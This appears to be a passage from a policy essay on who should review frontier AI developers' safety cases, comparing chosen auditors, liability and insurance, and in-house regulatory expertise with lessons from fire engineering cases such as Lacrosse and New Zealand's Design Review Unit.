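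METR's record partly answers the concern that reviewers may be captured. It said publicly that Anthropic's argument about misalignment was inadequate, that the company may have crossed a warning threshold without saying so, and that the company had redacted most of the best evidence. A captured reviewer would hardly have written this. But Anthropic did not pay METR for the research assessment, and METR's value depends on its reputation for candour. A commercial auditor that needs next year's contract may behave differently. METR also acknowledges that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. If developers stopped inviting critical reviewers, published reviews would become more reassuring even if the models were no safer.

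Anthropic's criteria require evaluators to have expertise in testing frontier models and to own no stake in the company they evaluate. These rules are sensible, but the company still decides who meets them. SB 813's ban on fees that depend on the result removes the most direct incentive to write a favourable report, but an auditor may still expect such a report to bring more work.

Even honest auditors can't fully protect the public if a developer can shop around. Suppose a safety case is unsound, and any one auditor has a 20 percent chance of missing the flaw. A developer that quietly tries three auditors and publishes only the best report has a

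1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49 percent

chance of getting a clean one. With five auditors the chance is 67 percent. Nobody in this example is corrupt, and each auditor is right four times out of five. Bavaria's rule that fire reviewers must report a refusal to the authority would help here. An AI regulator could require developers to register every audit before it begins, and auditors to report any that ended early.

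Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement for much the same reason. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between audit firms and developers, and they call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They would create a nonprofit body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one for company auditors in the United States. The government would approve its standards, and it would have the power to withdraw accreditation. It could repeat a sample of audits to find out how often each firm misses problems, which the firm's customers would have no way to learn.

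Letting developers choose their auditors has some advantages. Developers will show more to people they trust with their secrets, and Anthropic might not have given desks to six people it didn't know. A company can also start quickly with an evaluator it knows. As a compromise, the regulator could name three qualified auditors and let the developer reject one, for example because it also works for a competitor. This would keep out an auditor with a real conflict of interest without letting the developer pick the most lenient one.

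Staffing is a fair concern, although the reviews would need fewer people than it might seem. METR's research assessment took about six months of one person's time. If ten developers each produced two safety reports a year, and each report needed that much work on each of the four kinds of risk on the European list, the reviews would take about 40 full-time people. Any large accounting firm could hire that many in a week, but few of them would know how to draw out a model's hidden abilities, and any developer can offer a job to those who do, as METR's disclosure illustrates.

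A reviewer who works with several developers depends less on each one. METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the same month for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot on the risks from AI agents inside companies. If one of them had refused to show something that the other three had shown, METR would at least have known that the request was reasonable.

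Even under good terms of engagement, the developer can end the arrangement, which is the last weakness SE Gyges lists. Anthropic was free to drop the check on its computing power. An invited auditor can report that it was denied access, as METR did, but only someone with a legal right of access can insist on getting it.

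## Professional liability and insurance

Professional liability is the legal duty to pay for harm caused by professional work below the standard of an ordinarily competent practitioner. It appeals to a regulator who can't judge a safety case, because people who might have to pay for their mistakes may take more care even if no official checks their work. A court can also order a company to hand over its records, though normally only after something has gone wrong.

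### The ordinarily competent engineer

A professional can be wrong without being negligent. English courts ask what an ordinary member of the same profession would have done, a test that goes back to a 1957 case about a doctor. A court held in 1984 that an engineer who advertises exceptional skill only has to meet the ordinary standard. But according to the case summary *Professional to use Skilled Persons Ordinary Care*, a professional who actually knew of a danger can't escape blame by showing that most colleagues would not have known.

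The best-known statement of the test for engineers arose from a disaster at Abbeystead in Lancashire. In May 1984 a water authority invited villagers to see its underground valve house. Methane from coal deposits more than a kilometre down had collected in an empty tunnel, and when staff started the pumps, the water pushed the gas into the valve house. The gas exploded and killed 16 people.

In 1987 the High Court put 55 percent of the blame on the designers, Binnie & Partners, 30 percent on the water authority and 15 percent on the contractor. All three appealed, and the Court of Appeal held the designers solely liable. In a judgment in that appeal that lawyers still quote, Lord Justice Bingham said that an engineer must know what ordinary colleagues know, keep up with new developments about as well as they do, and recognize the limits of his own skill. He added that an engineer need not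 be "a paragon, combining the qualities of polymath and prophet".

Bingham dissented on the result and would have cleared Binnie & Partners, but the other two judges outvoted him. So even in civil engineering, an old profession with plenty of textbooks, senior judges with the same evidence disagreed about whether a competent designer would have allowed for the gas.

Bingham also explained how a judge who isn't an engineer should choose between engineers. *Eckersley v Binnie*, a summary of the case, reports that the judge need not accept an opinion because its author is eminent, and can take account of obvious partisanship. Otherwise, a reasoned opinion from a qualified expert deserves "a coherent reasoned rebuttal". A council officer who has a fire report and a critical peer review of it could reasonably follow the same rule.

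The test works only if the profession broadly agrees on how to do the job. Estates Gazette reports that a chartered surveyor won an appeal because the trial judge had relied on a structural engineer's view of what a surveyor should have done. The court said it would be slow to find a professional negligent without evidence from the same profession. Suppose someone sues the fire engineer who assumed a medium fire in the market hall. If several respected fire engineers testify that they would have assumed the same, the claim will probably fail, even if a fast fire was the better choice.

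However, courts can still find that a whole profession has been careless. *The Professional Standard of Care* cites a 1930 judgment in which Lord Tomlin said, in effect, that repeating careless conduct does not make it any less careless. A court applied this principle after a fire in Melbourne.

### The Lacrosse fire

In November 2014, a resident on the eighth floor of the Lacrosse apartment tower left a cigarette butt in a plastic food container on the balcony. A smoke detector went off at 2.23 a.m. When firefighters arrived six minutes later, the fire had climbed the outside to the 14th floor, and six minutes after that it reached the roof. About 400 people got out without injury. The fire had spread through about 4,000 square metres of aluminium panels with a solid polyethylene core, similar to the cladding that burned at Grenfell Tower less than three years later.

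The apartment owners sued the builder, LU Simon. The state's civil tribunal, VCAT (2019), found that LU Simon had taken reasonable care but had to pay anyway, because Victorian law makes a builder guarantee that its materials are suitable and legal. LU Simon could then recover most of the money from the professionals it had relied on, all of whom had been careless.

The fire engineer, Thomas Nicolas, did not carry out the full assessment it had agreed to do, and failed to warn anyone that the panels broke the building code. The building surveyor, a private firm called Gardner Group, issued the permit without questioning a gap in the fire engineer's description of the walls. The architect, Elenberg Fraser, specified panels "indicative to Alucobond", a brand name, and then failed to make sure that the builder's sample, from a different brand, met the code.

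| | Tribunal, 2019 | Court of Appeal, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Fire engineer | 39% | 42% |
| Building surveyor | 33% | 30% |
| Architect | 25% | 25% |
| Smoker | 3% | 3% |

The owners claimed at least A$12.8 million. The tribunal ordered the builder, LU Simon, to pay A$5.7 million at once. It rejected about A$194,000 and deferred its decision on the other A$6.8 million, which was mostly the cost of replacing the cladding. Nobody had asked for an order against the smoker, so LU Simon bore the smoker's 3 percent share.

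Gardner Group had an apparently strong defence. Under Victorian law, professionals are not negligent if many respected practitioners in Australia widely accepted their conduct as competent, unless the court finds that opinion unreasonable. The firm called three other building surveyors as expert witnesses, and the tribunal accepted that surveyors had commonly approved such panels. According to *Lacrosse appeal*, an account by the law firm Kennedys, Gardner Group also argued that it hadn't known the panels were highly combustible, and that Australians had used such panels on tall buildings for 40 years without incident.

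The tribunal still rejected the defence. It found no sign that anyone had examined the practice critically, and called the surveyor's reading of the code "infected by confirmation bias". A casual question to a fire engineer would probably have revealed the danger. The surveyors took four decades without a serious fire as evidence that the panels were safe, but that record was equally consistent with nobody having yet left a cigarette where it could start one.

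The Court of Appeal upheld almost all of this in March 2021, but accepted the surveyor's argument that asking about the missing description would have changed nothing, because the fire engineer already knew that the design used these panels. Two months later the court moved 3 percent of the blame from the surveyor to the engineer. Kennedys' *The Victorian Court of Appeal reapportions the contractors' responsibility for combustible cladding* reports that the court found the fire engineer most responsible "by a clear margin", as the only professional who knew that the panels were a fire risk and did not comply with the code.

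A judge with no training in fire engineering had therefore overruled a common professional practice, and few people now think he got it wrong. But he had a lot of help, and the case took more effort than any council could spend on a routine approval. The hearing lasted 22 days and involved 91 volumes of documents. Five fire engineers met with a facilitator for two days and signed a joint report, then answered questions together for two more days. All this happened nearly eight years after the surveyor issued the permit.

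The judge also had a written rule to apply. The surveyors had relied on a clause that allows bonded laminates in some places where the code otherwise requires non-combustible material, provided that each layer is non-combustible. A lawyer can see that a layer of solid polyethylene, which is combustible, makes it difficult to rely on that clause. No clause specifies how fast a fire grows in a hall full of exhibits, so a judge who had to decide that would depend much more on what fire engineers usually do.

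### When insurers stopped covering fire work

Engineering firms buy professional indemnity insurance, which pays negligence claims against them, because few could pay millions of dollars themselves. After Lacrosse and Grenfell, insurers in Australia and Britain raised their prices, and many stopped covering claims that involved cladding or fire safety.

These exclusions applied to old work as well as new. Indemnity policies normally last a year and cover claims made during that year, whenever the professional did the work. A fire engineer who signed a design in 2012 with full insurance could find in 2020 that the new policy excluded cladding, and the engineer's firm would then have to pay any cladding claim about the 2012 building from its own funds. Careful engineers lost cover too, because insurers mostly excluded the type of work without assessing how well each engineer did it.

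Australian building surveyors and certifiers needed insurance to stay registered. If the states had insisted on full cover, many certifiers would have had to stop work, and construction would have stopped too. In 2019 Victoria, New South Wales and Queensland changed their rules to let certifiers practise with policies that excluded cladding. This kept certifiers in business, but people whose buildings had dangerous cladding were less likely to find anyone who could pay. The same year, Victoria's government announced A$600 million to replace the worst cladding, partly funded by a levy on new building work.

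In England, some private inspectors couldn't renew the insurance they needed to stay approved, and their unfinished jobs went back to the councils. Mortgage lenders also began asking for a specialist's assessment of the outer walls before lending on flats in tall blocks. Few qualified people could get insurance to sign these assessments, so sales fell through, and in 2021 the government promised to back the insurance. The number of buildings that needed assessing had also risen sharply, so it is hard to tell how many fire engineers gave up this work because of insurance. But liability had clearly made some competent people less willing to assess the buildings that most needed it.

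### The limit on deterrence

Suppose a reviewer has a 1 percent chance of wrongly passing a system that goes on to do $1 billion of harm. The expected loss to the public is $10 million. But if the reviewer has only $10 million in savings and insurance, it can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is 1 percent of $10 million, or $100,000. Any harm beyond $10 million makes no financial difference to the reviewer.

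Suppose another month of testing would cost $500,000 and halve the chance of a mistake. The public would gain $5 million on average, so the testing is well worth doing. But the reviewer would save only $50,000, so it has no financial reason to do the testing.

| Most the reviewer can pay | Its expected loss | What it saves by halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| $100 million | $1 million | $500,000 |
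| $1 billion | $10 million | $5 million |

These figures assume that the victims always win. If they can prove negligence only half the time, every figure in the last two columns halves. Even half may be too high for a field with no settled practice. Splitting the blame makes less difference. A reviewer with a 30 percent share of $1 billion would owe $300 million, far more than it has.

The Lacrosse fire was small enough for ordinary liability to work. Even 42 percent of the owners' whole claim would be about A$5.4 million, which a normal insurance policy could cover. A comparable fire that killed 70 people would have caused much greater losses, but the fire engineer would have had no more to lose.

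A law could require reviewers to carry $1 billion of insurance. An insurer who believed the risk was 1 percent would then have to charge at least $10 million for each review. A large AI developer could afford that, but it would end outside review for most buildings. Insurance shifts the loss from the reviewer to the insurer, so it would make reviewers more careful only if careful reviewers paid lower premiums or if reviewers had to cover part of each loss themselves.

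### Who could be sued over an AI safety case

If a developer argues in a safety case that a model is safe and the model then harms someone, the developer is the obvious defendant. A frontier developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could pay for $1 billion of harm in full, so for harms of that size, inability to pay weakens deterrence much more for its reviewers than for the developer.

The injured person would still have to show that the developer fell below an ordinary standard of care, and in AI that standard barely exists. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want them to, and finds little agreement about the main risks. Take the developer whose testers got a score of 36 on the virus questions when a better team could have got 70. It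 could probably find respected testers to say that they too would have stopped at 36. (Licensure would help here, because a profession with an examination has had to write down what its members should know.)

A developer would have a weaker defence if it already had the higher score. If its second team got 70 and the safety case reported only the 36, the usual practice of other companies would be a poor excuse, because the developer knew better. The fire engineer at Lacrosse took the largest share of the blame for the same reason. Negligence law seems most useful for AI in such cases, because it punishes concealment that a reader of the safety case can't detect. But someone has to find the second score, and a company that expects lawsuits may prefer not to record such results.

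Suing the auditor would be harder. At Lacrosse, the owners had a claim against the builder, and the builder had contracts with the surveyor, the architect and the engineer. A hospital attacked by someone using an AI model has no contract with the company that audited the model. Common-law courts are also more reluctant to hold professionals liable to strangers for purely financial losses than for injuries or property damage, and many cyberattacks cause mainly financial losses. The developer could sue an auditor it had hired, but it would have to explain why it relied on an outsider's opinion of its own product.

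Some of the best reviews so far came from small nonprofits that took no payment from the developer. A serious risk of being sued could quickly end this work, as it drove people away from assessing cladding. A sensible law would protect reviewers who make honest mistakes and say clearly what they did not check. It would still hold reviewers liable if they certify things they never looked at, as the Florida bridge reviewer did.

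The regulator that accepted the safety case would probably pay nothing. Since a House of Lords decision in 1990, for example, English councils have not had to pay owners for the cost of defects that building control missed. Public bodies would approve very little if they had to cover the losses from everything they approved, but without that liability, the threat of a lawsuit won't make an AI regulator read a safety case more carefully.

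### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut is about to test whether an outside certificate should help a developer in court. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) sets up a pilot from July 2027 to June 2030, in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) to verify AI models. Each applicant proposes which risks to check for, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it.

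If a verified model injures someone or damages property and the victim sues, the developer can show the certificate to the court. The certificate counts only for the risks that the state approved the IVO to check, so one covering dangerous medical advice wouldn't help the developer in a case about hacking. The developer also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO about something important or ignored a correction that the IVO required. The certificate isn't admissible when the state brings the case.

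The act does not make the certificate a complete defence or set how much weight a court should give it. This seems right after Lacrosse, where a qualified surveyor issued a permit after making the same mistake as everyone else.

The pilot could supply some of the agreed practice that courts need to judge negligence. If five IVOs publish measurable targets and developers begin to meet them, a court can compare a careless developer's conduct with those targets. But the IVOs might set their targets low to attract developers, and a jury may not be able to tell a demanding IVO from a lenient one.

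Connecticut's department can withdraw its approval of an IVO if a model the IVO verified causes the kind of harm it was checking for and the failure reveals a serious weakness in the IVO's methods. The department needs some expertise of its own to judge that, but it has to run the whole pilot within its existing budget. It must also evaluate the results by the end of 2028, 18 months after the pilot's start. The Lacrosse owners waited more than four years for a first ruling, so the evaluation will probably come too early to show anything about how certificates work in court.

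### Insurers instead of chosen auditors

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Gabriel Weil (2026), a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes making AI developers buy liability insurance, so that they are checked by an insurer that loses money if it is wrong. The insurer would examine the developer before setting a price, using its own specialists or an outside testing firm. It could require better security or monitoring as a condition of cover, and it would keep checking the developer while the policy ran.

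An insurer that is too strict loses clients, just as a paid auditor does, but it also has to pay the claims if it is too lenient. Weil's main example is Underwriters Laboratories, the American body that certifies electrical goods. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who wanted honest tests of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. Insurers also developed boiler inspection, and American car insurers fund their own crash-test institute.

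The government's job would also be simpler. It would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, which regulators already do for other kinds of insurance. An official who couldn't understand a safety case could still notice that one developer paid three times as much as another for the same cover, and ask why. Weil expects insurers to charge more when a system is hard to evaluate, which would reward developers for letting outsiders examine their systems.

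One obvious objection is that insurers have no record of AI disasters from which to calculate a price. Weil replies that they insured satellites before there was any history of satellite losses, and formed pools to cover nuclear reactors before any had melted down. The nuclear example offers limited support, because in 1957 private insurers would offer only $60 million per accident, and Congress had to add $500 million of public money and cap the industry's liability at the total.

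Even a correct price is hard to recognize when losses are rare. Suppose an insurer covers ten developers, each with a 1 percent chance a year of causing a ruinous claim. The chance that it gets through ten years without one is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent

An insurer that charged half the proper price could therefore look very successful for a decade and take customers from rivals that had priced the risk correctly. The managers who set the price might have retired by the time the claim came in. An incompetent fire engineer benefits from the same kind of luck. Regulators do at least make insurers hold reserves, but they can judge whether the reserves are adequate only if they have some idea of the risk.

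Insurers may also exclude the risk, as they did with cladding. Since the beginning of 2026, American insurers have had standard wording they can use to exclude claims about generative AI from business policies. A law making insurance compulsory would have to forbid such exclusions for the harms that matter, and it is unclear whether any insurer would then sell the cover. Weil would accept that a developer who can't afford the premium has to slow down or change what it is doing. That is fair as long as the premium reflects the danger and not just the insurers' ignorance.

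Weil concedes that the plan does not work for the largest harms. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and no insurer could pay for an AI disaster on that scale. Because such a disaster would bankrupt the insurer, it would base its premiums on small and medium claims and ignore larger ones. It would have no more reason than a paid auditor to care whether the chance of the disaster is one in a thousand or one in a million.

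For those harms, Weil suggests other measures. Every frontier developer could be required to pay a share of the damages from any catastrophe that one of them caused, as American nuclear operators are, which would give each company a reason to care about its rivals' safety. The government could cover losses above some limit. Courts could also award heavy damages after a near miss, based on the disaster that nearly happened. The company would still be solvent and able to pay, so this avoids the limit that insolvency puts on deterrence. But a court would have to estimate how likely the disaster had been, and experts would disagree about that by factors of ten or more.

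Weil also argues that much the same precautions prevent small and large harms. This is convincing for security against theft and for keeping AI agents inside their test environments, where minor and severe failures can begin the same way. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because an insurer that mostly pays claims for bad advice and minor hacks has little reason to hire a virologist.

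Finally, insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments to the government and be liable for false ones. This might be the most useful part of the proposal for a regulator, who would get a second opinion on each safety case from someone with money at stake. But for the largest risks, having money at stake no longer gives the insurer enough reason to be honest. The regulator would then need people who could tell a dishonest assessment from a mistaken one, and Weil had wanted to leave that kind of judgment to the insurers.

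## Building expertise inside the regulator

A regulator can also hire its own specialists. They would not depend on a developer or an insurer, and a specialist who reads every safety case should get better with practice. New Zealand, Scotland and England have each tried to gather fire engineering expertise in one public body. New Zealand's attempt is the most useful to study, because auditors later compared the reviewers' advice with the designs.

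### New Zealand's Design Review Unit

New Zealand's fire service used to object to designs too late. *An independent review of the New Zealand Fire Service's role* (Mills, 2009) describes a ten-storey Auckland office building that a developer was turning into flats. The council agreed to a single escape route, and the developer sold flats on that basis. The fire service challenged the decision after work had begun, and the dispute lasted about two years.

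The Building Act 2004 was meant to bring out such objections earlier. Councils had to send the fire service certain applications, mainly for public and commercial buildings that departed from the standard solutions. The fire service had ten working days to send back a memo on escape routes and the needs of firefighters. It could not ask for more than the building code required. The council had to consider the memo but still made the decision.

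The fire service set up a Design Review Unit in April 2005 and staffed it with fire engineers. By 2009 it was getting around 700 applications a year. Its manager told Mills that about a quarter came with too little documentation and that only about a tenth of the rest were adequate, which means roughly one application in 13 was good enough as submitted.

Putting the reviewers in one place gave them plenty of practice. Aurecon's *Technical Audit of New Zealand Fire Service Design Review Unit* (Wade, 2009) used a list of 1,209 projects, of which three engineers had each reviewed more than 200. A Scottish council officer may see only one complex design every year and a half. But most of the New Zealand projects were simple. The audit found that the unit spent less than five hours on 75 percent of them and more than 15 hours on only 1.4 percent, or about 17 projects, so even a national unit sees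 few hard cases in a small country.

### What the four audits found

The fire service commissioned two audits in 2006 and two in 2009, and let the auditors choose which files to examine. Thomas (2006), in *New Zealand Fire Service Design Review Unit Audit*, read 26 cases and found no adequate fire engineering report. Many contained no engineering analysis, only statements that something was adequate in the writer's "expert judgement". Others included long computer printouts from which it was hard to tell what the engineer had modelled.

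*Technical Audit of New Zealand Fire Service Design Review Unit* (Kurban and Chow, 2006) examined another 26 later that year and found acceptable engineering methods in only 8 percent. All four audits rated the unit's work more highly than the designs it reviewed.

| Audit | Cases | Engineers' methods acceptable or better | Unit's memos technically acceptable or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, May 2006 | 26 | No adequate report | Competent overall |
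| Kurban and Chow, November 2006 | 26 | 8% | 62% |
| Aurecon, September 2009 | 25 | 30% | 80% |
| Wade, September 2009 | 24 | 42% | 96% |

This apparently steady improvement may not be real. The auditors relied on their own judgement, and the two who reported in the same month were 12 points apart on the engineers' methods. Aurecon thought the standard of fire reports had not changed. Its percentages are also rough, since one row of its results adds up to 110% and two others repeat the November 2006 figures exactly.

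The finding that about 40 percent of designs had an inadequate investigation or analysis comes from Wade, not from Aurecon, which also selected 25 reports. Wade dropped one project because the file contained no fire report. Of the remaining 24, ten had an investigation that was not thorough enough and nine had an analysis that was not rigorous enough. Wade doesn't give the overlap, so the share of designs with at least one of these faults could be anywhere from 42 percent, if the nine were all among the ten, to 79 percent, if none were. The "about 40 percent" figure is close to the most favourable end of that range.

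Two-thirds of the designs in Wade's sample also followed the standard solution with small departures or none, so the audit covered mostly ordinary buildings. Only eight designs made major departures, and none of them made acceptable use of the international guidelines for fire engineering.

A council officer would struggle to notice some of the mistakes. One engineer justified a combustible ceiling by calculating the average temperature of the smoke layer, although the gases right under a ceiling can be much hotter than the average. Another used the number of people the first tenant expected instead of the higher standard figure for that kind of space, although the next tenant might fill the building.

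The unit's engineers often found departures from the rules that the designers had missed. But Wade only had time to spot-check the calculations, so the audit can't show how many serious errors both the designers and the unit missed.

### Experts who fell back on the rulebook

The unit knew the subject but didn't always use its knowledge. Thomas noticed that in almost every memo, the unit advised the council to make the designer follow the standard solution or justify the departure. That advice is reasonable once or twice, but giving it 26 times doesn't require a qualified fire engineer. Thomas thought it discouraged good engineered designs as well as bad ones.

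Two of the better fire reports in Aurecon's sample got longer and more technical reviews, but Aurecon considered these reviews poorer overall. The reviewers concentrated on the departures from the standard solution and gave too little weight to the low risk of the activity or to added protection such as sprinklers. So the unit was better at catching bad engineers who broke simple rules than at the work that required experts.

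One likely reason is that the ten-day limit left little time to understand an unusual building. Another is that the unit worked from a checklist and standard clauses, which made its memos consistent but probably also alike. People in the industry also told Mills that the fire service had good reason to be cautious, since its crews fight the fires and it gains nothing from cheaper construction.

Wade gives an example of where this caution could lead. A designer wanted to leave out self-closing fire doors between serviced apartments and a shared exit route, and to add sprinklers and smoke detectors. The unit's engineer correctly objected that the designer had offered no calculations, but then concluded that the design would make the building significantly less safe, which nobody had shown either. A reviewer of an AI safety case needs to keep these two judgments separate. A developer's failure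 to show that a system is safe is enough to send the case back, but concluding that the system is dangerous requires its own evidence.

The unit had little chance to correct such habits because it rarely heard what happened after it sent the memo. The council might follow the advice, ignore it or accept a good answer from the designer. Thomas wrote that the staff's efforts might be "falling into a black hole". Reviewers learn much less from working on hundreds of designs if nobody tells them which of their objections were right.

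The councils had the opposite problem, because they made the decisions but many had nobody who could judge an engineered design. After an expensive scandal over leaky buildings, they were also afraid of being sued. Some forwarded the unit's memo to the applicant and the applicant's answer back to the unit, for several rounds. Fire engineers complained that the unit refused to discuss designs with them directly, even when a phone call might have cleared up a misunderstanding. Mills defended the refusal on the grounds that the unit's legal duty was to advise the council. He was probably right about the law, but the refusal meant that the two people who understood the calculations, the unit's reviewer and the applicant's engineer, couldn't discuss them with each other.

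### Why detailed review became less common

Meacham's study for the Scottish Government says that after a later change in the regulations, councils only had to consult the fire service, and they usually did so on the engineer's brief. As a result, the study says, the service no longer routinely reviewed designs in great detail.

One was a deliberate move to give advice earlier. Mills had suggested that the fire service give its views before and during design, then check at the approval stage only that it had been consulted and that the designer had dealt with its advice. Davis (2022), writing as one of the service's engineering managers in *Designing fire safety into New Zealand buildings*, explains that advice is more effective before the design is finished. This is sensible, because an engineer can easily change the escape stairs on a first sketch but hardly at all on a final drawing. However,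 there may be no calculations to check at the sketch stage.

The other part was probably a side effect. Under the New Zealand Gazette (2005) notice, councils did not have to send the fire service a new building's design if it followed an official compliance document. The New Zealand Gazette's *Notice that Copies of Certain Applications for Building Consent Must be Provided* (2012) kept that exemption in almost the same words. But a month earlier, the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice of Revocation of Compliance Document C* (2012) had made C/VM2, the verification method with ten set fire scenarios, a compliance document. New buildings designed by calculation under C/VM2 could therefore skip the fire service's review.

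Some review has continued. The unit still exists under another name, and Fire and Emergency New Zealand's *Fire Engineering Unit* lists 12 engineers who comment on briefs and review designs at the approval stage. Auckland has meanwhile used outside reviewers to cover the shortfall. Auckland Council's *Fire Protection Guide* (2019) requires a brief for every C/VM2 design, followed by peer review from an engineer the council has approved.

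### Scotland's hub

Scotland considered a smaller version of the same idea, a central hub that would help councils check complex fire designs. In a feasibility study, Meacham looked at how other countries structure such checks and rejected the most thorough systems. In Germany and Singapore, several qualified people check each design in turn, which gives a lot of confidence but needs far more fire engineers than Scotland has. Meacham preferred to sort designs by difficulty, as Japan does, so that the scarce experts review only the hardest, and also saw a place for outside peer review.

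The hub would have needed outside experts because its workload would have justified only two or three engineers. Scotland has perhaps 20 fully performance-based designs a year. Even if each took 200 hours to review, far longer than New Zealand's unit spent on almost any review, the total would be 4,000 hours, or the work of about two and a half full-time engineers. Few engineers, if any, know every field that a complex design draws on, so a team that small would lack important expertise whenever one of them was away. The hub could still keep the records, notice when two councils were treating the same problem differently, and know which outside experts to call.

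The Scottish Government eventually backed a broader body, the Scottish Building Standards Hub, which opened in 2024. Fife Council hosts the hub, which gives all 32 councils training and technical help. Scotland has therefore pooled some of the knowledge, but each council still makes its own decisions to approve or refuse.

### England's Building Safety Regulator

After the Grenfell Tower fire, England also moved that power to a national body, the Building Safety Regulator. Since October 2023, anyone who wants to put up a higher-risk building, mostly a block of flats at least 18 metres or seven storeys high, has needed the regulator's approval before starting work. The regulator is supposed to decide within 12 weeks for a new building and eight weeks for work on an existing one.

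By the middle of 2025, applications for new buildings were taking roughly three times as long as the target. The regulator had the legal power to decide them but not enough specialists of its own. For each application it had to assemble a team, typically including a building inspector and a fire safety specialist. Setting up a national regulator had not increased the number of fire engineers, and it drew many of its team members from councils and fire services that were already short of them.

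Bad applications took up much of their time. In 2025, a House of Lords committee examining the regulator heard its complaint that most applications did not show how the building would meet the regulations. The committee also heard from developers that nobody had told them what a good application looked like. Both complaints may have been fair. New Zealand's auditors had described much the same problem in 2006 and had recommended written guidance on what a submission should contain.

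In June 2025, the government announced new leaders, more than 100 extra staff and a faster process for the regulator. The regulator set up an in-house team for new buildings, so it no longer had to borrow people for each one, and began sending batches of applications to engineering firms. In January 2026 it left the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, and became a separate body under the housing ministry. Bringing some experts in while sending other work out was sensible, although the engineering firms also work for the developers who submit the applications.

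Builders had to wait for the regulator's decision, even though the delays were very expensive. An AI regulator with the same powers and the same shortage might take nine months to review a model that its developer expected to replace in six. It would then face strong pressure to approve the model without reviewing it. None of the AI regulators discussed so far has the power to delay a release, so a slow review would finish after people had started using the model.

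### The public bodies that can examine AI

Three public bodies arguably have the most expertise in frontier AI. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology ministry, tests models and researches their risks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, does similar testing. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The staff and budget figures below date from 2024 and 2025.

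| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 125, for all its work | More than 100 technical staff | Small team within the national standards agency |
| Money | Commission budget, including a €9 million tender for outside help with AI safety | About £66 million a year | Up to $10 million set aside by Congress in 2024 |
| Power over developers | Can demand documents and access, and fine | None when founded | None when founded |
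| Access to models | By right | By agreement | By agreement |

The AI Office has the strongest legal position. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate a model itself when a developer's documents aren't enough to show compliance, or to investigate a serious risk. It can request access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the testing. METR had no right to such access at Anthropic. A developer that refuses the Commission access can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

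Only some of the Office's 125 staff work on the safety of the most capable models, because the staff also deal with AI policy, research funding and help for European companies. The €9 million tender was meant to buy technical help on risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Office can also consult a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who can formally alert it to a dangerous model and so give it a reason to begin an evaluation. The panel has a lot of knowledge, but its members have other jobs and meet only occasionally, so they can't spend a month trying to raise a model's score on a virus test.

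Britain's institute has people who do that work full time. It has tested models before release, including versions of Claude and OpenAI's o1 that it tested jointly with its American counterpart in 2024. It needs the developers' consent, so a company can decide which version to hand over, how long the testers get and what they may publish. Most developers have reasons to cooperate, because the institute finds faults they would like to fix and governments notice who refuses. Those reasons are weakest when a developer suspects the testers will find something that would delay a release.

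The British testers therefore have more skill than the European officials, but only the officials have a right of access. The two groups could help each other, but a British tester can't use the Commission's legal powers unless the Commission appoints them, and developers may object to sharing secrets with a second government. New Zealand's experts and decision-makers found it hard to work together even though they were in the same country.

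The American center shows how fragile such a body can be. Its budget was small from the start, and when it was renamed, it was given a new emphasis on national security and competitiveness. A director who has to redefine the center's purpose every few years will find it harder to keep specialists, whatever the salaries.

### Pay, fees and people who leave

In 2025, the British institute advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000 a year. That is generous for a civil servant, but a leading AI company may pay an experienced researcher several times as much. Some people accept the lower salary because they care about the work or want to see models from every developer. Others come for two years and leave with knowledge that a developer will pay for.

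People move between AI developers and government institutes in both directions. The British institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the American institute, had worked at OpenAI before founding a research nonprofit. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. A regulator that refused to hire anyone from a developer would lose many of the best candidates. Regulators can more easily keep new recruits away from their old employers' safety cases for a year or two and have at least two people read every case.

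A regulator can also train its own experts. Fire and Emergency New Zealand offers several full scholarships a year at the University of Canterbury. Its engineers investigate real fires and do most of the fire safety design for the organization's own fire stations, so they keep practising the kind of work they review. AI testers could similarly spend part of their time investigating incidents and building new tests.

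The regulator can charge the companies it reviews, so money need not be the obstacle. New Zealand's unit charged councils NZ$175 an hour in 2009, and three-quarters of its reviews cost less than NZ$875. It later dropped the charge, according to Hutt City Council's *Get a fire engineering review*. England's regulator also bills applicants by the hour. Hourly fees are fair to applicants with simple cases, but they make every extra question look like an attempt to raise money.

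A yearly levy, like the one New York will use to pay for its new office, avoids this. Suppose a regulator employed 40 reviewers at $1 million each, including plenty of computing time and salaries well above the civil service scale. Ten developers splitting the bill equally would each pay $4 million, which is 0.8 percent of revenue for a company that earned $500 million. The regulator would also need permission to pay such salaries, and a government may find this harder to accept than the levy because a tester could earn more than a minister. The law should set the levy by formula so that a developer can't threaten the regulator's budget during an argument about its model.

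### How much expertise a regulator needs to use outsiders

A regulator that hires outside reviewers needs fewer experts than one that does every review itself. It still has to choose the reviewers, tell them what to look at and sometimes disagree with them, and these tasks require different amounts of knowledge.

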